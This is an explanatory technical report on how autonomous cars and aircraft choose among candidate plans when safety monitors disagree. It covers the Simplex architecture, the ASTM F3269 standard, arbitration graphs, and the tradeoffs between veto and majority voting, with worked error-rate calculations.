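# Choosing a plan when safety monitors disagree in an autonomous system

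## Plans, monitors and the ways monitors disagree

An autonomous vehicle, aircraft or robot must plan its next few seconds of action many times a second. The planning software is usually too complex for engineers to prove it safe before release, partly because much of it consists of neural networks. Many designs therefore add a run-time assurance layer, in which a trusted monitor checks each plan from the untrusted planner while the system is running. If a plan looks dangerous, a switch hands control to a simpler recovery function. *CoSafe* (2026), a proposal for coordinating several automated cars at once, defines such a layer as one that either passes a planned trajectory through or overrides it.

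When a system has several plans and several monitors, the monitors will sometimes return contradictory verdicts on the same plan, and the system needs a way to turn those verdicts into one action. In *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) asked what a car with two differently designed driving systems should do when the two disagree. They noted that the safety reports of General Motors and Waymo gave little detail on how those companies resolved such inconsistencies.

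### From sensors to a chosen plan

*The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023), which presents a design for automated cars, describes the usual chain of parts. Cameras, radar and other sensors feed a world model, which is an estimate of where the vehicle is, what surrounds it and how those surroundings will change. A motion planner uses the world model to produce a candidate plan, typically a trajectory, which lists the states the vehicle should be in at successive moments. Low-level controllers turn the chosen trajectory into steering and acceleration commands, and the actuators carry them out. A complete chain from sensing to planning is called a channel. A car may have several channels. They share the actuators and perhaps some of the sensors, but each builds its own world model and proposes its own plan.

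Before the system acts, a monitor checks a candidate plan, or the current state of the system, against a safety requirement and returns a verdict, which is either pass/fail or a graded risk. A collision monitor, for instance, can use a world model to test whether the planned trajectory ever brings the vehicle too close to the predicted position of an object. If the monitor uses the planner's world model, it can detect a badly planned trajectory, but it cannot detect a pedestrian who is missing from that model. A monitor with its own sensors and world model can detect the missing pedestrian as well.

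The arbiter then uses the verdicts to select which plan to carry out. If it accepts none of the candidates, a fallback such as automatic emergency braking takes over. In the design of Hanselaar and colleagues, this cycle repeats with each sensor update, typically every 0.05 to 0.2 seconds, so a bad verdict may last only a moment.

A good monitor is not enough if the arbiter handles its output badly. *AutoAgent0* (2026), which proposes a safety layer for automated driving, describes an encounter with animals crossing the road. One of the monitors compared used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for the distance a vehicle must keep from other road users, and it requested braking. The planner's original plan had a higher score, so the arbiter chose it over braking. The vehicle braked later, but this did not prevent a collision.

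### False alarms, misses and availability

A pass-or-fail monitor can fail a safe plan, which is a false alarm, or pass a dangerous one, which is a miss. In collision monitors, the typical causes are ghost objects, which the sensors report when nothing is there, and missed objects, which they fail to report.

Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024) show how easily both can arise in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*. They ran three driving systems that have driven real cars (Baidu's Apollo 5.0, Autoware.Auto and comma.ai's openpilot) through the same simulated traffic at a crossroads. A script drove the car, so none of the three could change the scene for the others. Apollo was the most capable, yet it detected a fast cyclist only after the cyclist had crossed the car's route, while Autoware.Auto tracked the same cyclist from the moment of reaching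 the crossroads. In another run, Apollo wrongly predicted that an oncoming truck would cross the car's path. A collision monitor that relied on Apollo's world model could have passed a plan that would hit the cyclist and failed a plan that would go safely past the truck.

The researchers ran the systems one after another instead of side by side in one vehicle, and only Apollo was made for city streets (the version of Autoware.Auto was a parking demonstration, and openpilot is for highways). Their total of 42 errors is therefore weak evidence of how often such systems go wrong on the road. But the comparison does show that the best system can be wrong when a weaker one is right, so an arbiter that always trusted the best one would sometimes reject a correct answer.

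False alarms reduce availability, the share of time or of cases in which the system can continue its task. Hanselaar and colleagues point out that a vehicle is certain to avoid accidents only if it stays out of traffic, so driving always carries some risk. They add that a false alarm can also reduce safety if it triggers a harsh fallback manoeuvre.

Designers can suppress false alarms, for example by requiring a warning to persist before the system reacts, but then they should expect more misses. One monitor that *AutoAgent0* examines warns when the planner's scores for its candidate plans look uncertain, and it intervenes only after three consecutive warnings. In an encounter with a pedestrian, the warning did not last that long, and the vehicle hit the pedestrian.

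### Two kinds of disagreement

Suppose two monitors check whether a plan leads to a collision, one using a camera and the other using radar. If one passes the plan and the other fails it, there is a conflict of evidence, and one of the monitors is wrong because the plan either leads to a collision or does not.

The vehicle can easily detect such a conflict, but it cannot tell from the conflict alone which monitor is wrong. Hanselaar and colleagues similarly note that comparing two whole channels reveals a difference, but neither channel measures the ground truth, meaning what is really on the road. In supervised testing, the human driver stands in for the ground truth, but a driverless car has no one to do this. When the outputs are more detailed than pass or fail, both can be wrong at once. For example, two channels may place a pedestrian in two different locations when the pedestrian is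 in neither.

Suppose a collision monitor passes a plan to steer around a stalled truck, but a road-rule monitor fails it because the plan crosses a solid line. Both verdicts can be correct, since the plan avoids the truck and breaks the rule. This is a conflict of requirements. If every other candidate plan also breaks some requirement, no plan satisfies all the monitors, even though none of them has made a mistake.

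More evidence can, in principle, settle a conflict of evidence. It might come from a third sensor or from another look a fraction of a second later. A conflict of requirements remains however good the sensors are, so someone has to decide which requirement takes priority. In practice, the designers decide this long before the vehicle meets the truck.

Requirements can be based on different standards. Fu and colleagues found that they had to judge driving errors against three: ground truth, traffic rules and human intuition about how a car ought to drive. Missing a pedestrian is an error against ground truth, speeding breaks the traffic rules, and an overcautious plan may conflict only with intuition.

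Whether a verdict is a false alarm therefore depends on which requirement the monitor was supposed to check. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) makes this explicit in its study of driving models that write out their reasoning before they produce a trajectory, and of monitors that raise a flag when the two do not match. The evaluation scores the flags twice, once against labels for whether the reasoning and trajectory are consistent and once against labels for whether the trajectory would create a hazard. If a model writes that it will stop but then plans to keep driving along an empty road, a flag is correct by the consistency labels and a false alarm by the safety labels.

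In a running system, the two kinds of conflict can be hard to tell apart. When the animals crossed the road in the *AutoAgent0* comparison, the RSS monitor requested braking and the uncertainty monitor did not trigger. The uncertainty monitor measures only how unsure the planner's scores are, and a planner can be confident and wrong. The two results therefore only appear to be conflicting evidence about the animals, and an arbiter would misread the uncertainty monitor if it recorded the lack of a trigger as a pass on collision risk.

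Channels can also propose different plans without any monitor rejecting either one. Fu and colleagues observe that if one channel steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, both plans may be safe. A system that stopped whenever its channels differed would lose availability in such a case without becoming safer. This is one reason their design, Daruma, checks each channel's plan against the other channels' world models.

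### Faults and functional insufficiencies

A component can give a wrong answer because something in it has broken or because it was never good enough for the situation. Engineers call the first a fault. Examples are a flipped bit in a memory cell and a software deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever. The second is a functional insufficiency, a limit in what a function can do that causes danger although nothing has broken. Fu and colleagues describe a car turning right at a junction while a pedestrian walks towards the road. Every part of the system works as built, and the camera system detects and tracks the pedestrian correctly, but the software fails to predict that they will cross, so the human driver has to take over.

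The car industry has separate safety standards for faults (ISO 26262) and insufficiencies (ISO 21448). Törngren and colleagues call the two "intrinsically different" because engineers can find and fix faults, or tolerate them by adding a backup, whereas performance limits always remain to some extent. They also point out that the standard method of hazard analysis treats faults as independent of the driving situation, while performance limits commonly depend on it. For example, low sun tends to blind a camera when the car is driving toward the sun and needs the camera to see ahead.

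The difference between faults and insufficiencies determines what a second copy of a monitor can detect. If a memory error strikes one of two identical copies of a program, their outputs will differ, and a simple comparison will reveal the fault. But if the program has an insufficiency, such as being unable to recognise a half-hidden pedestrian, both copies will miss the pedestrian and their outputs will agree. Hanselaar and colleagues conclude that pairs of identical systems cannot detect insufficiencies, and that channels have to differ in design for a comparison to reveal them. Differently designed perception systems also differ in many small ways that do not matter, so designers who want protection against insufficiencies have to accept frequent disagreement.

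How much this matters depends on how common insufficiencies are compared with faults. The figures researchers cite most come from California, where the Department of Motor Vehicles required companies testing automated cars to report every disengagement, meaning every time the driver or the system switched off the automated mode during a test. Fu and colleagues classified the causes in more than 2,500 such reports from 2021. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, gives the full breakdown: 69% insufficiencies, 14% faults, 9% unclear and 8% out of scope. In the out-of-scope cases, the system correctly switched itself off and no hazard followed. Half of the insufficiencies concerned the world model and 43% the motion plan.

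Insufficiencies thus outnumber faults by about five to one, but the ratio is less certain than it looks. Fu and colleagues counted a fault only where the report clearly claimed one. If a software bug made a car fail to detect a pedestrian and the company reported only the failed detection, they would presumably have counted it as an insufficiency. The reports are also free text without set categories, and companies differ in what they count. Waymo, for example, simulates what would have happened if the driver hadn't intervened and leaves out cases where nothing bad would have happened.

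Such figures changed considerably over the next two years. Khan and colleagues found that Apple alone filed about 73% of the 8,216 reports for 2022, and that only 3% of that year's reports had a distinct description, while the rest repeated the same wording. System problems, which in their classification include hardware and software issues, rose from 11% of reports in 2022 to 24% in 2023, while planning problems fell from 30% to 9%. They attribute such shifts partly to companies joining and leaving the programme. Human drivers started 86% of the disengagements over the two years, some only out of caution.

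California has since dropped the requirement to file disengagement reports, under rules its DMV adopted in April 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The DMV explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies will now report takeovers that follow a malfunction or degradation of the driving system. It is not obvious whether a wrong prediction about a pedestrian counts as either, so the new data may be worse than the old for comparing insufficiencies with faults.

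The evidence supports only the rough conclusion that insufficiencies were a large part, and probably the larger part, of what went wrong in testing. Fu and colleagues also have some separate evidence that insufficiencies are serious. In 32 road-test videos covering nine brands of driving system, they found 71 scenarios with an insufficiency. They judged that 62 of these could have ended in a collision or another hazard if the driver had not stepped in or other road users had behaved differently. Companies had published some of the videos and may have picked flattering ones.

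### Three plans and three monitors

In this invented example, a car is driving on a road with two lanes in its direction, separated by a solid line. The system has three candidate plans, in order of preference: continue, change lane, slow down. Three monitors check each plan. Two are collision monitors, one using cameras and the other radar, and the third checks the road rules. The fallback, which no monitor checks, is a hard stop in the current lane.

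| Plan, in order of preference | Camera collision monitor | Radar collision monitor | Road-rule monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Pass | **Fail** (object ahead) | Pass |
| Change lane | Pass | Pass | **Fail** (solid line) |
| Slow down | **Fail** (car close behind) | Pass | Pass |
| Fallback: hard stop in lane | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

"Continue" and "Slow down" each involve a conflict of evidence, because the camera and radar monitors check for the same thing and return opposite results. "Change lane" involves a conflict of requirements. The two collision monitors both find the other lane free, the rule monitor reports a solid line, and all three may be right.

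The arbiter has to choose a plan without knowing whether there is an object ahead, or whether a car behind is close enough to hit this one if it slows down. If there is no object, the radar monitor's verdict on "Continue" is a false alarm; if there is one, the camera monitor's verdict is a miss. For "Slow down", the camera monitor's verdict is a false alarm if no car is that close behind, and otherwise the radar monitor's verdict is a miss. If both dangers are real, "Change lane" is the only candidate that avoids a collision, and it is illegal. If neither is real, the car could drive on. The uncertainty also affects the hard stop, because a car behind matters for that manoeuvre too.

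Each candidate plan has two passes and one fail, so the verdicts alone do not determine which one the car follows. That depends on the arbiter's selection rule.

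## Any monitor may veto, and a simple fallback takes over

The most cautious selection rule gives every monitor a veto. The arbiter carries out a plan only if all the monitors pass it, and if no candidate passes, a simple fallback takes over. When two monitors disagree, the arbiter doesn't have to work out which is right, because a single fail is enough to reject the plan.

The main argument for the rule is that engineers don't have to prove the planner safe. Even if they managed it once, they would have to do it again after every update. Instead, they need to trust only the monitors and the fallback. Both can be much simpler than a planner, since neither has to drive well.

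The rule also makes misses rarer, because a dangerous plan is accepted only if every monitor that could have caught it misses it. However, one false alarm is enough to reject a safe plan. This tradeoff seems acceptable if rejecting a plan causes only a few seconds' delay and a crash would kill someone.

### Checking an answer is easier than finding one

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with two sorting programs. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly, but cannot prove the same for a fast, complicated one. They can still use the fast program if they check its output, because checking a list's order in one pass takes much less work than sorting it.

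That check alone would pass a program that returned a sorted list with half the items missing. Sha therefore lets the fast program change the list only through a small verified component, which can rearrange items but cannot add, change or delete them. A timer limits how long the fast program can run, and if its answer is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that even a person could do the fast sorting.

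Driving is harder to check than sorting. Sha concedes that for a physical system it may be impossible to tell whether a controller's command is correct. He proposes a weaker test of whether a simple, trusted controller could still handle the resulting state. If it might not, the system rejects the command. Otherwise the system gives the command "the benefit of doubt", even though it may be poor.

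### The Simplex architecture

Engineers call this design the Simplex architecture. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper that Sha co-wrote, and its use in aerospace to an article he published in 2001. The design has a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and decision logic that switches between them. In each cycle, it works as follows:

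1. The sensors report the current state of the system, such as its position and speed.
2. The complex controller proposes a command.
3. The decision logic predicts the state that this command would lead to.
4. It checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe from that state.
5. If so, the system executes the complex controller's command. If not, the simple controller takes over.

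Step 4 is stricter than checking whether the predicted state is itself safe. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and its simple controller can only brake, at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. At 24 metres, the car hasn't hit anything, but the simple controller can no longer prevent the collision. If the decision logic runs every tenth of a second, the car covers another 2 metres before the next decision, so the logic must reject a command to keep going at any distance below 27 metres. A real car would need a further margin for slow brakes and inaccurate sensors.

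The same reasoning gives a general proof. Let R be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The decision logic accepts a command only if the next state will also be in R. If the system starts in R, it never leaves, because every accepted command keeps it in R, and so does the simple controller whenever it is in charge.

The proof doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so engineers can replace that controller without redoing the proof. But it assumes that the system has accurate information about its current state and the limits of R, and that it predicts its next state correctly. These assumptions are hard to meet for a car in traffic, because R depends on what other drivers will do, and a car that has failed to detect a pedestrian has inaccurate information about its current state.

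Aircraft come closer to meeting them. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller for normal flight and a secondary one that uses control laws from the Boeing 747. Those laws had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable.

For the simple controller to serve as a fallback, Sha requires that faults in the complex software be unable to corrupt it or the switching software, and that the simple controller run on time and function correctly under all the faults the designers have assumed. Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on the 2001 article, adds that reliability depends less on how diverse the components are than on having a simple and reliable core. Hanselaar and colleagues, by contrast, want channels to differ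 in design so that comparing them can reveal insufficiencies.

Basic Simplex has only one test for switching. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) added a rule that uses an uncertainty monitor alongside the usual check on the system's state. When a design has more than one test, its designers must also decide what happens if the tests disagree.

### Run-time assurance in aircraft

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) turns the same idea into an industry standard. ASTM wrote it mainly for drones but intends parts of it to apply to crewed aircraft too. It covers any "complex function" that engineers have not assured by the usual aviation methods. They build four trusted parts around this function: an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch, and one or more recovery functions.

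The complex function can even be a person. In one of ASTM's examples, a ground collision avoidance system, the untrusted part is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. The system leaves the pilot in control until the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then flies a recovery manoeuvre and hands control back once the aircraft is heading clear of the terrain. A version of this system flies on US Air Force F-16s.

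ASTM treats a system as having failed when it leaves the predefined bounds, its term for the limits of safe operation. The safety monitor must activate a recovery function earlier, when the system crosses a trigger threshold inside those bounds. In the braking example, the trigger threshold would be the 27-metre mark, and the limit of safe operation would be contact with the obstacle.

After a trigger, the recovery function may bring the system back inside the threshold, so the complex function can resume. It may instead keep the system between the two boundaries, which is safe but leaves the recovery function in control. If the system crosses the outer boundary, the run-time assurance has failed. Designers must allow for the whole sequence of detecting the problem, choosing a recovery function, switching to it and completing the recovery.

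The standard also defines where the protection applies. Let M₁, M₂ and so on be the sets of operating conditions in which each monitor can detect misbehaviour, and let R₁, R₂ and so on be the sets in which each recovery function can keep the system safe. Then:

coverage = (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …) ∩ (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …)

At least one monitor and at least one recovery function must work in each condition. Engineers have to establish this during design, and ASTM allows the system to operate only in the conditions covered. An extra monitor can fill a gap in coverage, which is a good reason to have several.

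When monitors may conflict, ASTM requires an arbiter that takes each monitor's recommendation and produces exactly one choice. If several recovery functions are available, there must be a priority scheme, such as selecting the one with the lowest-risk outcome. But ASTM does not require each monitor to have a veto. The system must switch to a recovery function when it crosses the trigger threshold, but designers can decide how to combine the outputs of several monitors to determine whether it has crossed. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped revise the standard, say the design can also be used for voting among monitors. They call for more detailed research on arbitration between monitors.

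So the standard strongly supports having a trusted fallback, but gives much weaker support to letting any monitor trigger it. ASTM also recommends, but does not require, that designers set the threshold to prevent frequent switching back and forth and to give an acceptable false-alarm rate, which the designers define.

### Trying the next plan before the fallback

Simplex hands over to the simple controller as soon as its one complex controller proposes something unacceptable. A system with several candidate plans can try the others first. Spieker, Le Large and Lauer (2024), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, do this with an arbitration graph, a hierarchy of behaviours such as following a lane, changing lane and parking. An arbiter at each branching point chooses among the behaviours or arbiters below it. Each arbiter runs the following algorithm:

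1. It filters the options, keeping those that apply in the current situation. A lane change to the left applies only if there is a lane to the left that the car may legally enter and enough space in it.
2. It sorts the remaining options from best to worst, for example by a fixed priority or by estimated cost.
3. It takes the best option and obtains its command, which for a car is a trajectory.
4. It sends the command to a verifier.
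5. If the command passes, the arbiter returns it and ignores the remaining options.
6. If the command fails, the arbiter goes back to step 3 with the next option.
7. If no option is left, it returns an error meaning that there is no safe option.

An outer loop updates the situation, runs the algorithm from the top of the graph and executes the result only if it has passed verification. The order in step 2 therefore determines which acceptable plan the car follows, but the car never follows a plan that the verifier has rejected, wherever that plan comes in the order.

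In the driving version, a command must be valid and safe. It is valid if the car can physically follow the trajectory and the trajectory obeys the traffic rules. To check safety, the researchers require each behaviour to supply a fail-safe trajectory along with the one it intends to follow. The verifier computes all the space that other road users could occupy under worst-case assumptions, and it rejects the command if the fail-safe trajectory overlaps with that space. This is close to the Simplex test, because the car may start a manoeuvre only if it has a way out of it.

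The error in step 7 is a problem for a moving car, which can't simply do nothing. Spieker and colleagues therefore add fallback layers below the normal behaviours. The car can continue its last planned trajectory, which helps if a planner fails briefly. If that is no longer suitable or safe, the car can follow the fail-safe trajectory. As a last resort it makes an emergency stop, which skips verification so that there is always a command to execute. The researchers say the stop must therefore be simple and deterministic and must not need any knowledge of the context. This makes the stop reliable as software, but the car brakes the same way whether or not a truck is close behind.

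The researchers first demonstrate these layers in the arcade game Pac-Man. A bug stops Pac-Man from finding a path to the last dots, and the first fallback, a random move, would take him into a wall. The verifier rejects the move, so he stays where he is. The researchers call this a safe state, which is true as long as the ghosts are far away.

Their driving test was a lane change in a simulator. They deliberately made the condition for changing lanes too optimistic, so that the car could select a lane change even with another car approaching fast from behind in the target lane. Without verification, the car selected the lane change at 1.9 seconds and collided with the other car at 5.3 seconds. With verification, the arbiter rejected the lane change because the fail-safe trajectory overlapped with the space that the other car might occupy. It chose the next option, following the lane, and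 the car slowed down until the other one had passed.

The algorithm worked as intended in this test, without an emergency stop. But the researchers handcrafted the scenario and planted the error that the verifier was supposed to catch, so the test cannot measure how often the verifier would reject a safe lane change in ordinary traffic. It is likely to do so fairly often, because it makes worst-case assumptions about other drivers.

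### Several monitors on a taxiing aircraft

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presents work by the aerospace company Collins as part of a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. Collins tested run-time assurance with several monitors on a neural network that steers an aircraft on the ground. The network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line of the runway or taxiway. The assurance layer has to keep the aircraft on the paved surface without stopping it unnecessarily on a runway.

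Three monitors make their own estimates of the distance from the centre line:

- The GPS monitor calculates it from satellite velocity measurements. This is the preferred estimate.
- The computer vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional image processing. The system uses it if GPS is unavailable or has a larger error.
- The inertial monitor calculates the distance from measured accelerations, starting from the best estimate of the other two. It is used only if both are unavailable.

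A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data, which helps determine when the system can lift a restriction. A selector continually picks the monitor with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager then commands normal speed, a slowdown or a halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitor's confidence to rise.

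To provoke failures, the team trained the network badly. In one test it had seen only morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and in another it had seen only afternoon images and had to steer at noon. The monitors intervened and maintained safety in both tests. As with the lane change, the team chose the failures, so the tests show that the design can catch a badly trained network, but not how often the monitors miss failures or raise false alarms.

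The Collins design keeps the simple fallback but does not give every monitor a veto. If the GPS and vision monitors disagree, the aircraft follows the more confident one, and the other cannot stop it. Cofer presents the variety of monitors as a way to maximise availability, since the system can continue when one of them drops out. If each monitor had a veto, adding more would reduce availability. The weakness of the design is that the more confident monitor can be wrong, and the system then overrides a correct warning from the other.

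Cofer also raises a general doubt about run-time assurance, which is whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the neural network. For taxiing, they seem able to, because the correct position is marked by a painted line in a known place, and GPS can measure the distance from it without machine learning. Recognising a pedestrian who is about to step off the kerb is much harder, and there may be no simple monitor for it.

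### NVIDIA's and Waymo's cars

Companies that build automated cars have adopted parts of this pattern. NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software, which debuted in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, drives mainly with a neural network that turns sensor data into driving decisions. A conventional safety stack, roughly what this report calls a channel, runs in parallel.

According to TechInformed's *CES 2026* (2026), NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang said that a "policy and safety evaluator" switches to the simpler stack when confidence is low. Simplex also switches to a simpler controller, but it does so when that controller may soon be unable to keep the system safe. If the evaluator relied only on the neural network's own confidence, it would have the same blind spot as the uncertainty monitor in *AutoAgent0*, which did not trigger when animals crossed the road.

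In June 2026, however, NVIDIA also described a layer of rule-based safeguards around its AI models, including automatic emergency braking and collision warning. The company says it has analysed and designed these functions to behave within defined bounds. They are closer to the trusted, simple part that Sha had in mind, but it is unclear from these descriptions how the car resolves a conflict between them and the evaluator.

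Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, describes something nearer to a veto in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). A separate validation layer checks every trajectory the driving system proposes against physical constraints and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that Waymo does this because even the best AI models still hallucinate, and a car on the road cannot just reload and try again.

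Waymo, however, describes its checker as AI-based and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and penalties. These techniques may well make the checker better at recognising danger in traffic, but their complexity weakens the original argument for a veto, which was that engineers could prove the checker correct because it was so much simpler than the planner.

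It is also uncertain whether the validation layer is independent of the planner. In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the model that generates the trajectories also produces descriptions of objects and roads, along with signals for validating the trajectories. If the validation layer relied entirely on this output, it would have the same weakness as any monitor that shares the planner's world model. Waymo does not explain in either post whether the layer has its own perception or what the car does after the layer rejects a trajectory. The company reports more than a ten-fold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers, but that figure is for the whole system and does not measure the validation layer's contribution.

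### The veto rule in the example

In the example of three plans and three monitors, each plan has one fail verdict, so the arbiter rejects all three in turn and the car makes a hard stop.

The camera monitor objected to slowing down because the car behind might hit this one, and a hard stop makes that more likely. The arbiter still chooses the hard stop because no monitor checks the fallback. The rule also gives crossing the solid line, the only objection to "Change lane", the same weight as a collision, although most drivers would cross the line to avoid an object in the road.

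The car may even have stopped unnecessarily, since a ghost object on the radar would have been enough to rule out "Continue". The general objection to the veto rule is that every added monitor brings its own false alarms. If five monitors each wrongly and independently reject 1 safe plan in 100, together they reject almost 5 in 100.

Defenders of the rule can reply that a rejected plan does not have to lead to the fallback. The arbiter needs only one plan that all the monitors accept, and engineers can give it more plans to choose from. In the example, a fourth plan might be to ease off the accelerator without braking. The car behind would have more time to react, and the distance to the object ahead would shrink more slowly while the sensors gathered more data. If all three monitors accepted this plan, the car would avoid the hard stop without overruling any of them. The simulated lane change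 ended similarly, with the car following its lane instead of making an emergency stop.

Generating extra candidate plans helps most when a false alarm affects only one plan. A ghost object in the lane can cause the radar monitor to reject every plan that stays in the lane. An extra plan then helps only if it avoids whatever triggered the veto, and on a narrow road there may be no such plan. The arbiter also has to generate and check all the candidates within a fraction of a second.

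More candidates also give the monitors more chances to miss a dangerous plan. Suppose all the available plans are dangerous, and the monitors together wrongly pass 1 in 100. With a single candidate, the car has a 1% chance of carrying out a dangerous plan. With 20 candidates, if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 18%, and the arbiter will select the first one that does. Spieker and colleagues suggest running a second copy of a planner that uses some randomness, in case the copy finds a safe command where the original failed. The copy might also find a dangerous command that the verifier fails to recognise.

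## The majority of monitors decides

Majority voting protects against both false alarms and missed dangers. When three monitors check for the same danger, the arbiter rejects a plan only if at least two of them fail it, so two correct monitors outvote one that is wrong. Under the veto rule, one oversensitive monitor can keep stopping the car. If the car relied on just one monitor, a single miss could cause a crash.

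*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW developed its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. In one of its examples, the car brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. An error by a single sensor therefore can't prevent braking when a pedestrian is there or cause it when there is none.

When one of three sensors disagrees with the other two, the system can follow the majority and keep operating. With only two sensors, it would have to stop or guess whenever they differed. Continuing to operate matters most for a vehicle that has nowhere to stop, such as an aircraft in flight. Hanselaar and colleagues note that majority voting among three systems is common in aviation.

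In the classic design, triple modular redundancy, three components perform the same task and a voter passes on the result that at least two of them share. The voter only compares results, so it needs no knowledge of flying or driving and can be simple enough to verify. No single component has to be trustworthy, which helps with tasks like recognising pedestrians, for which there may be no simple monitor.

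### False alarms and misses at each threshold

Triple modular redundancy is one case of M-out-of-N voting. Automotive IQ's *The first level-3 automated vehicle is on the road* defines an M-out-of-N system as one with N identical components that works if at least M of them function correctly. An arbiter can apply the same idea to monitors by rejecting a plan if at least M of the N monitors fail it. The veto rule is then 1-out-of-N, and a majority of three is 2-out-of-3.

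False alarms from monitors become more frequent as the threshold falls. Automotive IQ calls 1-out-of-N the "safest" arrangement, but that makes sense only when the sole danger is that every component stops working.

Suppose three collision monitors each fail 1% of safe plans and pass 5% of dangerous ones, and their errors are independent. Let a = 0.01 be the false-alarm rate of one monitor. For a safe plan, the chance of rejection is:

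- 1 − (1 − a)³ ≈ 2.97% if one fail verdict is enough, because the plan survives only if all three monitors pass it.
- 3a²(1 − a) + a³ ≈ 0.030% if the arbiter requires two. There are three ways for exactly two monitors to be wrong and one way for all three to be.
- a³ = 0.0001% if it requires all three.

Let m = 0.05 be the miss rate of one monitor. A dangerous plan gets through if too few monitors fail it, so the formulas appear in the opposite order. If one fail verdict is enough to reject the plan, all three monitors must miss the danger for it to get through, which has probability m³. If the arbiter requires two, at least two monitors must miss it, which has probability 3m²(1 − m) + m³. If it requires all three, a single miss lets the plan through, which has probability 1 − (1 − m)³.

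| Rule for rejecting a plan | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor on its own | 1% | 5% |
| At least 1 of 3 monitors fails it (veto) | 2.97% | 0.0125% |
| At least 2 of 3 fail it (majority) | 0.030% | 0.725% |
| All 3 fail it | 0.0001% | 14.3% |

The majority rule has about 34 times fewer false alarms and 7 times fewer misses than a single monitor. Of the other two rules for three monitors, the veto rule has three times as many false alarms as a single monitor, and the unanimous rule has almost three times as many misses.

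The majority rule produces a hundredth as many false alarms as the veto rule but accepts 58 times as many dangerous plans. Which rule is better depends on how often the planner proposes dangerous plans and how much worse it is to accept one than to reject a safe plan.

Suppose 1 plan in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of a million plans, the majority rule would accept about 7 dangerous ones and reject about 300 safe ones. The veto rule would probably accept no dangerous plans, but would reject about 29,700 safe ones. That is about 4,100 extra false alarms for each additional dangerous plan it rejects. This may be worthwhile if a false alarm means briefly easing off the accelerator, but it almost certainly isn't if it means a hard stop on a motorway.

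A car that checks ten plans a second gets through a million in about 28 hours. The car would reject a safe plan roughly every three seconds under the veto rule and every five or six minutes under the majority rule. Real monitors need much lower error rates than these invented ones, but the comparison shows why the veto is hard to keep as designers add monitors.

Voting helps here because each monitor is right more often than it is wrong. If a monitor's error rate is p, the majority's error rate of 3p²(1 − p) + p³ is lower than p when p is between 0 and ½, and higher when p is between ½ and 1. Condorcet's jury theorem extends this to larger groups. If independent voters all answer the same factual question and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. The benefit shrinks if the monitors tend to make the same mistakes.

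### Less testing for the same evidence

Voting can also reduce the amount of testing that engineers need to do. In the example that Werling and colleagues give, the team tests three sensors on the same 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, and the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. A sensor that has never failed in 1,000 attempts may still fail in future, so the researchers estimate the three miss probabilities as 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The chance that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is then

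p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011,

or about 1 in 90,000. (The three products each include the case in which all the sensors miss, so the formula subtracts it twice.) To reach the same estimate by testing only the complete system, the team would need about 100,000 successful stops without a failure, which is 100 times as much data.

Werling and colleagues warn that they sacrificed some realism in the numbers to keep their examples clear. The saving also depends on the sensors failing independently. Werling and colleagues assume this in their first analysis because a camera, a lidar (which measures distances with laser light) and a radar work differently. A thousand encounters are too few to confirm that assumption, since two sensors that sometimes fail together may never do so in a sample that small.

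### When the outputs are trajectories

Taking a majority vote is easy when sensors report whether a pedestrian is present, but harder when channels propose trajectories, because there are many ways to drive safely along the same road. Channels must differ in design to reveal each other's insufficiencies, so they will almost never produce exactly the same trajectory, even when nothing is wrong.

*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) examines a version of triple modular redundancy that allows for this. Three differently designed channels each do the whole driving task, and the voter uses inexact voting, which treats outputs as equal if they are similar enough. If at least two outputs match, the voter forwards one of them to the actuators. If all three channels produce outputs and none match,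 the car carries out a stop manoeuvre stored in advance.

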